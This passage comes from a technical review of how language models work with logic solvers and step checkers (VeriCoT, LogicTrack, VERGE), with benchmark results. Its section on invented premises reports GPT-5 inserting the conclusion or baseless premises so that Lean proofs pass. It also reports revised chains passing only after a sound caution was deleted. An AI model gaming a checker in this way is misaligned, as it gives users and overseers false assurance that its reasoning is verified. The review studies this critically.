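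A longer proof doesn't strain the solver itself at these sizes. The pipeline gets worse because the proof depends on more sentences, and the model has to translate all of them correctly. If it gets each needed sentence right with a probability of 98 percent, independently of the others, it gets five right 90 percent of the time and fifteen right only 74 percent of the time. (These are illustrative numbers, not measurements.)

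The model also has to use the same property name for the same idea throughout. If it gives one idea two names, the solver can't link the premises that use them and returns "undetermined". Giving two ideas the same name can be worse, because it can make the premises contradict each other. For example, Mason "does not measure ingredients", but the proof requires that he "measure precisely". If the model treats these as one property, the premises imply that he has customers and also state that he has none.

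GPT-5's chain-of-thought errors are mostly faulty inferences and misread premises. Wang and colleagues had four language models classify 169 of its wrong answers, and these two faults accounted for 76 percent. Invented facts accounted for another 18 percent. They caused 8 of the 15 errors on the shortest proofs but only 2 of the 40 errors sampled from the longest.

### Distracting facts and rules

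Wang and colleagues also added irrelevant material to the problems with six to nine steps. Adding copies of the facts and rules with other people's names hardly affected accuracy. Chain of thought stayed between 80 and 84 percent and the solver pipeline between 86 and 87 percent, with no downward trend as the number of copies grew.

Irrelevant rules that form plausible lines of reasoning lowered accuracy more. From the lowest to the highest level of distraction, chain of thought fell from 83.0 to 77.0 percent and the solver pipeline from 86.7 to 83.7 percent. An irrelevant rule cannot change the solver's answer if the translation is correct and the premises stay consistent, but it does give the model another sentence to translate.

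Across all 4,500 synthetic items, the solver's lead also grew with the number of rules, from 2 points on items with the fewest rules to 11 on those with the most. Items with many rules may have longer proofs, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the number of rules.

Two choices in building the data could have shifted all these results, probably in opposite directions. The stories began as formulas and are fairly easy to translate back, so Wang and colleagues treat the solver's advantage as an upper bound. They also had a language model answer each problem directly from the text, and discarded problems where its answer differed from the solver's. This removed stories that no longer matched their formulas, but also sound problems that the model got wrong. If the tested models fail on similar problems, the filter made the set easier for chain of thought.

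### Smaller models as translators

If the model only has to translate, a smaller and cheaper one might be enough. Wang and colleagues tested open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from three families: Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and the smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. Most models with up to 4 billion parameters, except Qwen3, often wrote formulas that the solver rejected. When formulas from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 ran, they gave the right answer to over 90 percent of ProofWriter and PrOntoQA problems, and the 32-billion-parameter version essentially matched GPT-5. Gemma 3 needed 12 to 27 billion parameters to be competitive. The DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters produced almost nothing usable because they kept solving the problem in words when asked for formulas.

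Wang and colleagues conclude that models of 14 to 32 billion parameters can replace much larger ones as translators. Their accuracy over all questions supports this for Qwen3, but less clearly for Gemma 3:

| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90.2 → 95.0 | 95.6 → 97.6 | 86.3 → 96.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 80.5 → 88.8 | 98.8 → 89.6 | 89.0 → 80.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.8 → 45.0 | 99.6 → 59.0 | 98.0 → 74.0 |

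GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, solved nearly all the problems by itself but scored 24 to 54 points lower when it translated them for a solver. Another experiment suggests that the model is able to write logic. In *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026), it scored 99.1 percent when translating ProofWriter problems for Prover9, with its reasoning effort set to high and a program checking that the formulas used a consistent vocabulary. The test samples differ, but the 45 percent score probably reflects the prompt and the required notation more than the model.

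A solver can also help a small model when it is used only during training. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one to reward valid new steps, which raised accuracy on ZebraLogic by up to 50 points.

### Scheduling and trip planning

Logic benchmarks state nearly everything in short, regular sentences. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tests three more practical tasks: finding a meeting time that suits several calendars, planning a trip through European cities, and arranging a day of meetings with friends across San Francisco. It also tests ZebraLogic, and uses 100 problems from each of the four tasks.

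Six models either solved each problem directly or wrote a program to solve it, in ordinary Python or with Z3. Four were reasoning models (GPT-5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B), and two were not (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B). If a program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times. Wang and colleagues did not allow revisions. For the three scheduling tasks, a plan counted as correct if it met every constraint in a hand-made list.

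Direct solving beat writing a program in 12 of the 16 combinations of reasoning model and task, and in 4 of the 8 combinations for the other two models. The total is 16 of 24, although the abstract gives 15. Only the weakest model, Qwen2.5-32B, generally did better with programs. Among the programs, ordinary Python beat Z3 in 15 of the 24 combinations.

The programs did worst on trip planning. In one problem, a traveller has seven days and wants to spend four in Madrid, three in Dublin and two in Tallinn, which adds up to nine. The trip fits only if each travel day counts for both cities, with Madrid on days 1 to 4, Dublin on days 4 to 6, and Tallinn on days 6 and 7. The problem doesn't include this rule, and a program that assigns each day to only one city will find no plan.

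Amonkar and colleagues did not single out this assumption as a cause of failure. Most of the sample of faulty programs they examined by hand contained a constraint that the model had written incorrectly, often through a slip such as ending a friend's availability at 16:00 instead of 18:00. Such a program usually still runs and prints a plan, so it doesn't trigger a revision. The models also often worked out an answer before writing the program, a habit discussed in a later section.

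These results support Wang and colleagues' finding that strong models no longer gain much from a solver, and here the models mostly lost accuracy. The two studies differ on harder problems. The solver's lead grew with difficulty in the synthetic proofs, but in the planning tasks and ZebraLogic, accuracy with Python programs was less than half as high on the fifth of problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest, in 10 of 12 combinations. One likely reason is that the extra sentences in a synthetic proof are as simple as the others, while the added constraints in a schedule contain times, places and durations, and a single wrong number can spoil the plan.

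The prompts may matter as well. Amonkar and colleagues showed the models the required output format but no sample program. He and Wang (2025) measured the effect of a sample in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* On ZebraLogic, GPT-4o scored 28 percent with chain of thought, 38 percent when it wrote Python without a sample, and 72 percent after seeing one program that translated a puzzle sentence by sentence. On EntailmentBank, whose problems depend on unstated knowledge, translation into Prolog without a sample cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 82 to 27 percent. He and Wang conclude that a solver helps when a problem requires a lot of search and little unstated knowledge. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so a solver may help newer models on fewer of these search-heavy problems.

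Translating a problem piece by piece can also prevent the decline on large problems. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash planned directly how to stack blocks, and their accuracy fell to 20 percent or less at 30 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model, correctly translated 30 percent of 100-block problems when it translated each in one go, and all of them when it received one sentence at a time. However, the planning program timed out on large problems, so the translations were compared with reference versions instead of being run.

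### Models from 2026

In November 2026, Canoğlu and Qara compared the methods on five recent models, most of them small, fast versions: DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. The table shows their average accuracy in percent. The last column is for a hybrid method that Canoğlu and Qara propose.

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Whole translation with Prover9 | Hybrid |
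|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ProofWriter | 87.0 | 97.2 | 96.8 |
| ProverQA, 6–9 steps | 65.0 | 71.5 | 78.8 |
| FOLIO | 80.9 | 77.5 | 88.4 |

All five models gained from the prover on ProofWriter, by 3 to 22 points, so the benchmark is not solved for every current model. On the longer ProverQA proofs, the average gain was 6.5 points, close to the 5.3 points that Wang and colleagues found for proofs of the same length.

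On FOLIO, translating the whole problem still lowers accuracy, as it did for LINC with GPT-4 in 2023. On the same 182 questions that LINC used, average accuracy with translation has risen only from LINC's 72.5 percent to 77.5 percent. In three years, models have improved much less at translating natural prose than at deduction from simple rules.

The hybrid method uses the prover more sparingly. The model writes its proof as a list of small steps, and Prover9 checks each one. If the model answers "true" or "false", that answer stands. If it answers "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the claim and then its negation, using the premises and the steps that passed. This suits the models' errors on ProverQA, where they answered "uncertain" for 47 percent of the statements that were in fact true or false, but rarely confused true with false. Across the four benchmarks, the prover corrected 326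 wrong answers and made 19 correct answers wrong.

It also replaced some wrong answers with other wrong ones, bringing the total number of wrong changes to 52. In 41 of these, the formulas contradicted each other. The method didn't detect the contradictions because it accepts the first proof it finds instead of always running both queries.

The strongest models of late 2026 have reduced the need for a solver on some search problems. In an October test in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved hard "Snowflake" puzzles, a variant of sudoku, almost every time and in under a minute. In April, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had solved none of an earlier set. The October models had much more difficulty with another set, Sudoku-Extreme.

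Stronger models still struggle with long chains of simple rules. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (October 2026), the accuracy of eight frontier models fell towards chance beyond ten steps, largely because they increasingly called provable statements unprovable. The problems contained no negation or recursion and fitted easily within the models' context windows. Rules this simple should be easy to translate and therefore well suited to a solver, but the experiment did not give the models one.

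## Checking each step of the reasoning: VeriCoT and LogicTrack

Most of the systems described so far use the solver to find an answer. A step checker instead tests the model's reasoning, so it only needs to translate the sentences that the reasoning relies on. This helps when the source is a long statute or a medical abstract.

Ordinary reasoning leaves out much of what a formal proof requires, so a step checker needs a policy for steps that it can't prove. *LLMSR@XLLM25* (Chen, Cao and Pan, 2025) used Z3 to check the reasoning of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on LogiQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions that test logic. Z3 succeeded about 72 percent of the time, and any step that the verifier could not decide counted as correct. VeriCoT, from November 2025, instead fails any step that the solver doesn't prove, but it lets a language model supply missing premises. LogicTrack, from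 September 2026, also accepts premises from a model, and it checks each step before the model writes the next one.

### How VeriCoT works

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, start with an empty list of accepted formulas and go through the reasoning in order. Each step is handled as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. It reuses the names from earlier steps, so that "Charlie" or "birth year" keeps the same meaning throughout, and adds new names where it needs them.
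2. Z3 tests whether the formula contradicts the accepted ones.
3. If there is no contradiction, Z3 tests whether the accepted formulas entail the new one. If they do, the step joins the list.
4. If they don't, the model proposes supporting premises from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates these, discards any that contradict the accepted formulas, and has Z3 test whether the step now follows. If it does, the step and its premises join the list.
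5. Optionally, a language model judges whether the added premises are acceptable.

In the paper's main example, the question is whether a boy called Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. The question includes his birth year and who he lives with, and a source document contains the eligibility rule.

| Step in the reasoning | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie's birth year is 2005, and he lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | Question |
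| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | None | |

The second step follows because 2023 minus 2005 is 18. The third is narrower than the rule in the document, so the rule entails it. By the fourth step, the list contains everything needed to derive the conclusion. Besides the verdict, VeriCoT returns the premises a reader has to accept to accept the reasoning. Reading these premises is much easier than searching a paragraph for the model's unstated assumptions.

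Feng and colleagues add that if the second step had wrongly given Charlie's age as "at most 15", VeriCoT would report a contradiction. But the premise in the table sets only an upper limit of 18, and an age of 12 would satisfy both formulas. Z3 could reject the step as unproved, but to find a contradiction it would also need a lower limit, such as a premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one. The label a faulty step receives therefore depends on which premises the model supplies.

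### Three kinds of failure

A chain of thought passes only if every step does. When a step fails, VeriCoT records one of three labels and continues with the next step.

"Untranslatable" means the model could not express the step in the supported logic or kept making syntax errors. In one SARA case, Alice paid Bob $3,200 for agricultural labor, and the question is whether section 3306(c)(1) of the tax code applies. The model answered correctly, but its reasoning included the statement that there "might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT could not express this possibility as a formula, so the whole chain failed.

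"Contradiction" means that the accepted formulas rule the step out. One example is a biomedical question about whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The model wrote that these channels let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass, and later wrote that they let through therapeutic macromolecules. VeriCoT had added the common-sense premise that these macromolecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, so the two steps could not both be true.

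The most common label is "ungrounded", which means that the step contradicts nothing but VeriCoT found no premises from which it follows. In one ProofWriter item, the mouse eats the tiger, and three rules lead from that fact to the correct conclusion that the mouse visits the rabbit. The model applied the rules correctly but added that no other animal eats anything, which VeriCoT could not support.

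The remark is false, since the item also states that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT labelled the remark ungrounded rather than contradictory because that sentence was not on its list. VeriCoT adds sentences from the source only when a step needs support, so it can miss a conflict between a step and a part of the document that the reasoning never used.

### How many answers VeriCoT verifies

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, did the translation and generated the premises in the tests. The ProofWriter sample contained only true and false statements, and BioASQ consists of biomedical questions with research abstracts. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three. All figures are percentages.

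| Benchmark | Chains that pass | Correct answers among those | Correct answers overall | Correct answers among chains that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 | 61 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 | 80 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 | 79 |

Out of 100 SARA answers, about 15 pass the check, and 13 of these are correct. Of the 85 that fail, 67 are correct and 18 are wrong. A user who accepted only verified answers would discard five sixths of the correct ones. Failing the check is also very weak evidence of an error, since 79 percent of the answers that fail are correct, compared with 80 percent of all answers.

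Feng and colleagues call a VeriCoT pass a strong predictor of a correct answer, and their ProofWriter results support this. About 181 of 400 chains passed, and 170 of those had correct answers, compared with the 137 expected from the overall accuracy. On SARA, about 56 of 367 chains passed, with roughly 48 correct answers compared with an expected 45. On BioASQ, the passing chains had about 72 correct answers compared with an expected 70. The differences on SARA and BioASQ are so small that they could easily be due to chance.

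Checking whether answers are correct tests VeriCoT only indirectly, because it is supposed to reject a right answer that rests on a bad argument. A direct test would compare its verdicts with human judgements of each step, but Feng and colleagues don't report one.

The pass rates are low partly because every step in a chain must pass. Even one irrelevant remark fails an otherwise sound argument. As a hypothetical example, if a chain has five steps and each passes independently with a probability of 69 percent, the whole chain passes only about 16 percent of the time.

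Most of the chains that VeriCoT passes depend on premise generation. Without it, the pass rate falls to 3.3 percent on ProofWriter, 2.9 percent on BioASQ and 0.6 percent on SARA, where only about two chains pass. A simpler baseline requires a proof only for steps that draw an inference and checks the other steps only for consistency. It passed 4.8 percent of SARA chains, and 94.1 percent of those had correct answers. This precision is higher than VeriCoT's but is based on very few chains.

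### Self-correction and fine-tuning

When a chain fails, the model can revise it using the formulas, verdicts and error messages. The table shows the results, in percent, before and after this self-correction.

| Benchmark | Chains that pass | Correct answers among those | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 → 60.1 | 94.1 → 90.1 | 75.8 → 74.1 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 → 33.4 | 84.3 → 86.3 | 81.4 → 82.0 |
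| SARA | 15.2 → 25.2 | 87.0 → 85.5 | 80.0 → 81.4 |

Many more chains passed, but the number of correct answers barely changed. Adding the model judge's assessment of the premises to the feedback made little difference.

The published examples suggest why. In the SARA example, the model made the chain verifiable by deleting its remark about jurisdiction, although the remark was a reasonable caution and the answer was already right. In the mouse example, the model deleted the false aside, which improved the reasoning but did not change the answer.

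The revised biomedical chain now relies on Cx43, a particular connexin channel, but still contains the original conflict. According to its premises, Cx43 channels are hemichannels, hemichannels let through nothing above 1,000 daltons, Cx43 channels let through macromolecules, and macromolecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons. All four can be true only if there are no macromolecules or no Cx43 channels. Z3 finds no contradiction because no formula requires macromolecules to exist.

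Feng and colleagues also used VeriCoT to select training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on reasoning chains written by Claude. On ProofWriter, randomly chosen chains left its accuracy at about 47 percent, while chains that had passed VeriCoT and the judge raised it to 51.1 percent. On BioASQ, the scores were 78.5 percent with random chains and 79.7 percent with verified ones. Further training on pairs of chains, one that passed and one that failed, raised the pass rate by about four points on each benchmark but changed accuracy by less than one point.

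Verified chains reach correct answers more often than randomly selected ones, which may account for the whole benefit. Where the correct answers are known, selecting chains by their answers would take less computation, but the experiment did not include this comparison. VeriCoT is more useful for training data that has no answer key.

### LogicTrack checks steps as the model writes them

VeriCoT checks an argument after the model has finished it. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues for checking each step before the model continues, because an early mistake may cause errors in later steps and the user may act on the answer before a final check is done.

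The model has to write each step in three parts. The context lists the given premises and earlier conclusions that the step uses. The explanation states any background knowledge, such as the fact that a father is a parent. The conclusion is the new claim. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, translates all three parts. Z3 then runs the refutation query to test whether the conclusion follows from the other two.

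LogicTrack then gives the step a score between 0 and 1:

score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

Here λ is a fixed weight. Fidelity is 1 if the formulas are consistent, the context comes from the given premises and not from the question, and a model judge accepts the background knowledge. Otherwise it is 0. Verification is 1 if Z3 proves the conclusion, and 0 if Z3 refutes it or the translation is still invalid after several attempts. A conclusion that Z3 neither proves nor refutes gets partial credit.

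The model may continue if the step scores at least 0.8 and the average of all steps so far is at least 0.5. With equal weights, a proved step that fails the fidelity test would score only 0.5. LogicTrack would then backtrack, giving the model the accepted steps and a short description of the fault so it can rewrite the step. If two attempts at the same position fail, LogicTrack keeps the highest-scoring candidate and moves on, so a finished chain can contain steps that never passed.

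### More verified steps, but not always more correct answers

Hu and colleagues tested seven small or inexpensive models on eight benchmarks. The model they call Gemini 2.5 is the Flash-Lite version. In the table, the first percentage is for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and the second is for LogicTrack.

| Model and benchmark | Unverified steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 75.6 → 27.8 | 79.3 → 77.6 |
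| GPT-4o-mini, ProofWriter | 37.5 → 23.8 | 54.3 → 79.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, LogiQA | 46.3 → 16.1 | 61.9 → 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QASC (school science) | 44.7 → 16.3 | 84.9 → 75.3 |

On FOLIO, Gemini's reasoning became far more verifiable, but its accuracy fell slightly, apparently by two questions out of 116. On ProofWriter, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose 26 points, with a much smaller improvement in verifiability. In the last two rows, verifiability improved a great deal, but accuracy fell by seven to ten points.

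The paper reports improvements in 133 of 168 comparisons. Of these, 104 are on two measures that depend on the share of verified steps. LogicTrack selects steps with the same translator and solver that later measure them, so better scores on those measures are expected. Accuracy, the more independent test, rose in 29 of 56 combinations of model and benchmark, fell in 18 and stayed the same in 9.

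Every model's accuracy improved across all questions combined, and the gains ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini to 7.8 for GPT-4o-mini. About half of GPT-4o-mini's gain came from ProofWriter. The share of questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly with every step verified rose from 21.5 to 46.6 percent.

The results on SARA's judgement questions show how loosely the two measures are connected:

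| Model | Unverified steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.0 → 68.4 | 77.9 → 77.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.6 → 10.8 | 60.3 → 73.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 37.7 → 20.2 | 59.9 → 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 → 9.9 | 52.9 → 63.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.7 → 17.5 | 59.9 → 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 → 24.3 | 62.5 → 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.3 → 20.0 | 65.8 → 68.4 |

Five of the seven models gained between 2.6 and 12.9 points, a good result on tax law. But Gemini, the most accurate model, had by far the fewest verified steps, and even fewer with LogicTrack. Llama finished with 90 percent of its steps verified and answered 64 percent of the questions correctly. Gemini may have had so few verified steps because GPT-4o-mini had trouble translating its reasoning. If so, the measure depends on the translator as well as on the logic.

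Two ablations on SARA used one part of the score at a time. With the fidelity score alone, GPT-4o-mini gained 10.7 points in accuracy, most of the 12.9 it gained with the full score. Llama gained 11.0 points, slightly more than with the full score, but the share of unverified steps rose for both models. With the verification score alone, that share fell from 32.6 to 15.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 39.1 to 7.9 percent for Llama, and accuracy rose by 12.9 and 9.6 points, respectively.

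So the solver accounts for nearly all the improvement in verifiability, but much of the gain in accuracy is possible without requiring a proof of each step. Some of the accuracy gain may come from letting the model try again. The ablations don't include a version that rewrites steps equally often without feedback, so they can't settle this.

Hu and colleagues also compared ways of searching for a better chain of reasoning. Following several candidate chains in parallel left more steps unverified than rewriting each failed step immediately. With the parallel methods, GPT-4o-mini was less accurate and Llama was slightly more accurate.

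The researchers also fine-tuned three open models on about 6,000 examples drawn from LogicTrack's own corrections. Many of these examples contain a faulty step, followed by a special backtracking marker and the verified correction. After fine-tuning, the models could backtrack without a solver. In one problem, the premises lead through a chain of invented categories to the conclusion that Alex is not cold. A fine-tuned model first argued that Alex belongs to a group that is dull and so can't be cold, then went back and followed the chain to its conclusion.

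Llama's accuracy rose from 55.1 to 68.1 percent, well above the 56.8 percent it reached with LogicTrack running. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models have partly internalised the checking. Llama's share of unverified steps doesn't support this, since the share rose on five of the eight benchmarks. Training on correct solutions to similar problems may explain much of the gain in accuracy.

### Premises invented to fit

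VeriCoT and LogicTrack both let a language model supply the premises that a step is missing. If a step is consistent with the accepted formulas but doesn't follow from them, the model can always add the step itself as a premise, and the step then follows trivially. When the model can add premises freely, the solver can therefore reject a well-formed step only if it contradicts something already accepted. Whether the remaining steps are justified depends on the quality of the added premises.

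In the earlier example of the three speakers, the inference "Ana speaks before Ben, so Ana is first" is invalid. It becomes valid if the model adds the premise that whoever speaks before Ben speaks first.

Something close to this happens in the corrected SARA chain. Its first step is that section 3306(c)(1) covers anyone who performs agricultural labor. To support this step, VeriCoT added the same statement as a premise, with an identical formula, and marked it as common sense. The statement may well be right, but it is a claim about tax law and should have come from the statute. An example from Chen and colleagues has a similar flaw, because it uses one sentence as both a step and the evidence for that step.

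Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, measured how often a model invents premises when a proof doesn't work. They used Lean, a program that checks proofs, with 303 problems from FOLIO and a similar benchmark. In one set-up, the model first translated the problem and then had to prove the conclusion without changing the translation. GPT-5 added premises anyway in 107 of 909 runs, usually after a failed attempt. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, the new premise was the conclusion itself. In 17 it was general knowledge, and in 13 it had no basis.

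This was rare when GPT-5 wrote the translation and the proof in one pass, and DeepSeek-R1 almost never did it in either set-up. In at least one case, GPT-5 added the conclusion as a premise but still answered "uncertain". Unlike VeriCoT, the experiment did not ask for new premises. Kim and colleagues could also detect the additions by comparing them with the fixed translation, but VeriCoT can't do this because it builds its set of premises as it goes along.

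VeriCoT uses a model judge to check premises. For a premise from a document, the judge is given the document and checks whether it contains the premise. For a common-sense premise, it checks only whether the premise is acceptable in context. The judges approved 87 to 96 percent of the premises from documents and questions, and 84 to 93 percent of the common-sense ones. The lowest common-sense rate was 83.9 percent, on SARA. At that rate, if a chain needed three common-sense premises and the judgements were independent, all three would be judged acceptable only 59 percent of the time.

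These ratings come from language models, and Feng and colleagues do not compare them with human ratings. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gives some reason to doubt them. Four small open models judged worked solutions to arithmetic problems, and some of the solutions contained an invented fact. The best judge rejected 29.3 percent of the solutions with an invented fact, and the other three rejected between 0.7 and 21.3 percent. But Madiraju asked the models only whether the answer followed, while VeriCoT's judge checks each premise separately, which should be easier. The largest model had 26 billion parameters, so stronger judges may do better.

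LogicTrack has stricter written rules but weaker enforcement. Its prompt limits explanations to links such as synonyms and definitions, and forbids using explanations to fill logical gaps. GPT-4o-mini both translates the explanations and judges them, and it is told to be lenient and flag only clear conflicts with the given premises. An invented fact often doesn't conflict with the premises because they don't mention its subject.

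*Safin-1.5* (2026) gives the language model a smaller role. The solver tries to prove both the claim and its negation, and identifies which links are missing. The model then judges only whether each proposed link is reasonable given the meaning of the original text. It doesn't reason towards the answer or revise a link after a failed proof, so it has less opportunity to adjust a premise until the proof succeeds. The method still relies on the model's judgement of which links are reasonable.

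Another problem is that a valid step may add nothing. A step passes if it repeats a premise or is true whatever the premises are. Ali and colleagues exclude both kinds of step when they reward a model during training. They count a step as novel only if the premises entail it, the puzzle's general rules alone don't, the earlier accepted steps don't already imply it, and it isn't equivalent to an original premise.

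The strictest policy is to add no premises. In the hybrid method of Canoğlu and Qara, the model cites the premises and earlier steps that support each new step, and Prover9 tests the step against only those. About 93 percent of steps passed, and 85 percent on FOLIO. Steps that applied a single rule rarely failed, but the prover rejected 21 to 29 percent of steps that combined several inferences or reworded a premise. The model's own answers were correct more often when every step passed (91 percent on ProofWriter) than when only some did (66 percent).

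These pass rates are far higher than the 3.3 percent of ProofWriter chains that VeriCoT passed without premise generation, but they count single steps rather than whole chains. Canoğlu and Qara also used newer models and had them write short steps with explicit support. Their benchmarks state nearly every fact that a proof needs. Tax cases and medical abstracts do not, so a checker that does not add premises would reject most sound arguments about them along with the bad ones.

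## How VERGE combines a solver with model judges

VeriCoT fails a whole chain of reasoning if it cannot express one remark as a formula, as happened with the "jurisdictional implications" in the tax case. VERGE, a system from January 2026, sends such remarks to a language model judge and uses the solver for claims about numbers, order and logic. It combines the verdicts of the solver and the judge into one score for the answer. When claims conflict, it shows the model that wrote the answer which ones to revise.

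*VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) has five authors, four of whom work at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Three of those four also worked on VeriCoT. AWS sells a related service, Automated Reasoning checks, which tests chatbot answers against a company's written policies. The four AWS authors also co-wrote the paper on that service, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues).

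### From a question to a list of claims

VERGE first lists the people, days and other entities in the text so that all later formulas use the same names. It then translates the text into formulas, and Z3 tests whether they can all be true together. If they can't, the model revises the translation.

This test cannot detect a missing premise, because leaving one out never creates a contradiction. In the published pseudocode, VERGE translates the text only once, before the first round, so a missing premise affects every later check. In one of the paper's examples, three houses stand in a row, Blue is immediately to the right of Red, and Green is somewhere to the left of Blue. The only possible order is Green, Red, Blue, but VERGE labels the claim that Red is first as "possible". The printed formulas omit the rule that two houses can't share a position, so they allow Green to stand in the same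 place as Red.

With the text translated, each round runs as follows:

1. The model answers the question, using any feedback from the previous round.
2. It splits the answer into claims that are each true or false on their own. Names replace pronouns, so "she speaks first" becomes "Ana speaks first".
3. It assigns each claim a type, which determines whether the solver or the judges check it.
4. For a claim that goes to the solver, the model writes three candidate formulas. If most of them are equivalent, Z3 runs the usual two queries and returns "entailed", "contradicted" or "possible".
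5. For any other claim, VERGE collects the verdicts of five judges. This is the soft check.
6. Z3 tests whether the claims can all be true together, given the text. This joint test leaves out claims that are already contradicted.
7. VERGE computes a score between 0 and 1. If the score is at least 0.75 and the joint test succeeds, it accepts the answer. If not, it sends feedback to the model and starts another round.

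VERGE stops after three rounds, or earlier if the score has almost stopped changing. It then returns the highest-scoring answer, even if no answer met the conditions for acceptance.

Singh and colleagues define six types of claim:

| Type | Example | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | x is a prime number between 5 and 20 | Solver |
| Logical | Everything in set A is also in set B | Solver |
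| Temporal | The event took place three days after the signing | Solver |
| Commonsense | Glass usually shatters when it falls on concrete | Judges |
| Vague | Most critics find the painting beautiful | Judges |
| Probabilistic | It will probably rain tomorrow | Judges |

Small differences in wording can change a claim's type. "More than 50 people attended" goes to the solver, while "many people attended" goes to the judges. The published prompt gives the model only three of the labels (mathematical, logical and commonsense) and puts vague claims under commonsense. This probably matters little, because the label affects the check only by determining whether a claim goes to the solver or the judges.

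### Three translations and a vote

Z3 tests the candidate formulas for equivalence in pairs by looking for a situation in which they differ, much as CLOVER does. VERGE accepts a formula if at least two of the three candidates are equivalent. Otherwise it labels the claim ambiguous and passes it to the judges.

For "Ana speaks before Ben", the candidates might be a < b, b > a and a + 1 ≤ b. These are equivalent for whole numbers, so the vote is unanimous. If one candidate were b < a, the other two would outvote it. For "Ben speaks soon after Ana", the model might write b = a + 1, a < b ≤ a + 2 and a < b. No two of these are equivalent, so the claim goes to the judges. The vote can therefore catch vague claims that the model sorted wrongly.

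The comparison leaves out the premises, which makes it stricter than necessary. The model could translate "Cy is second" as c = 2 or as "c is neither 1 nor 3". Both are right for a programme of three talks, but Z3 treats them as different because, without the premises, c could be 7. The list of settings gives a "consensus threshold" of 0.70. If it applies to this vote, all three candidates have to agree, because two out of three is only 0.67.

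Singh and colleagues call the method "multi-model consensus", but the appendix describes three candidates written by the same model. As with LINC's vote, the method can still select a misreading if the model repeats it.

Singh and colleagues do not test VERGE without the vote, but An and colleagues report such a test for the AWS service, which uses several models as translators. They ran 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents three times each, for 1,689 decisions:

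| Translations that must agree | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| One translation, no vote | 27 | 317 |
| Two of three | 14 | 191 |
| All three | 10 | 169 |

The strictest vote removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 correct ones. An and colleagues accept this tradeoff because their customers fear a wrong approval much more than a delay. The drawback is different in VERGE, where a claim without a majority still gets a verdict, but from the judges instead of the solver.

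### The logic that VERGE supports

VERGE restricts its formulas to two simple kinds of logic so that Z3 can in principle decide every query. Both are quantifier-free, meaning the formulas contain no "for all" or "there is".

One kind uses uninterpreted functions, which are names such as "Eats" that have no built-in meaning for the solver. The only built-in rule is that the same inputs always give the same result. The other kind uses linear integer arithmetic, which covers adding and comparing whole numbers and multiplying them by fixed numbers. It can express "Ben speaks two places after Ana", but not "x times y is 12", because that multiplies two unknowns. It also cannot express in general that a number is prime. The example in the table works only because the range is small enough for the formula to list 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19.

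VERGE also excludes recursive definitions, such as defining an "ancestor" as a parent or a parent of an ancestor. It sends claims that need any of these features to the model judges. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this is a serious limit for mathematics and algorithms.

VERGE can still handle many sentences with "every" by applying them to each entity on its list. With three speakers, "every speaker has slides" becomes three separate statements. This works if the list is complete. If the model left Cy off the list, the rule would cover only Ana and Ben, and Z3 could not detect the omission.

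The published prompt does not enforce the restriction. It has the model use Z3's most permissive setting, which accepts quantifiers and nonlinear arithmetic, and a formula in one of the paper's examples contains a quantifier ("there is a day"). So Z3 may still return "unknown" or time out.

### Vague claims in the joint test

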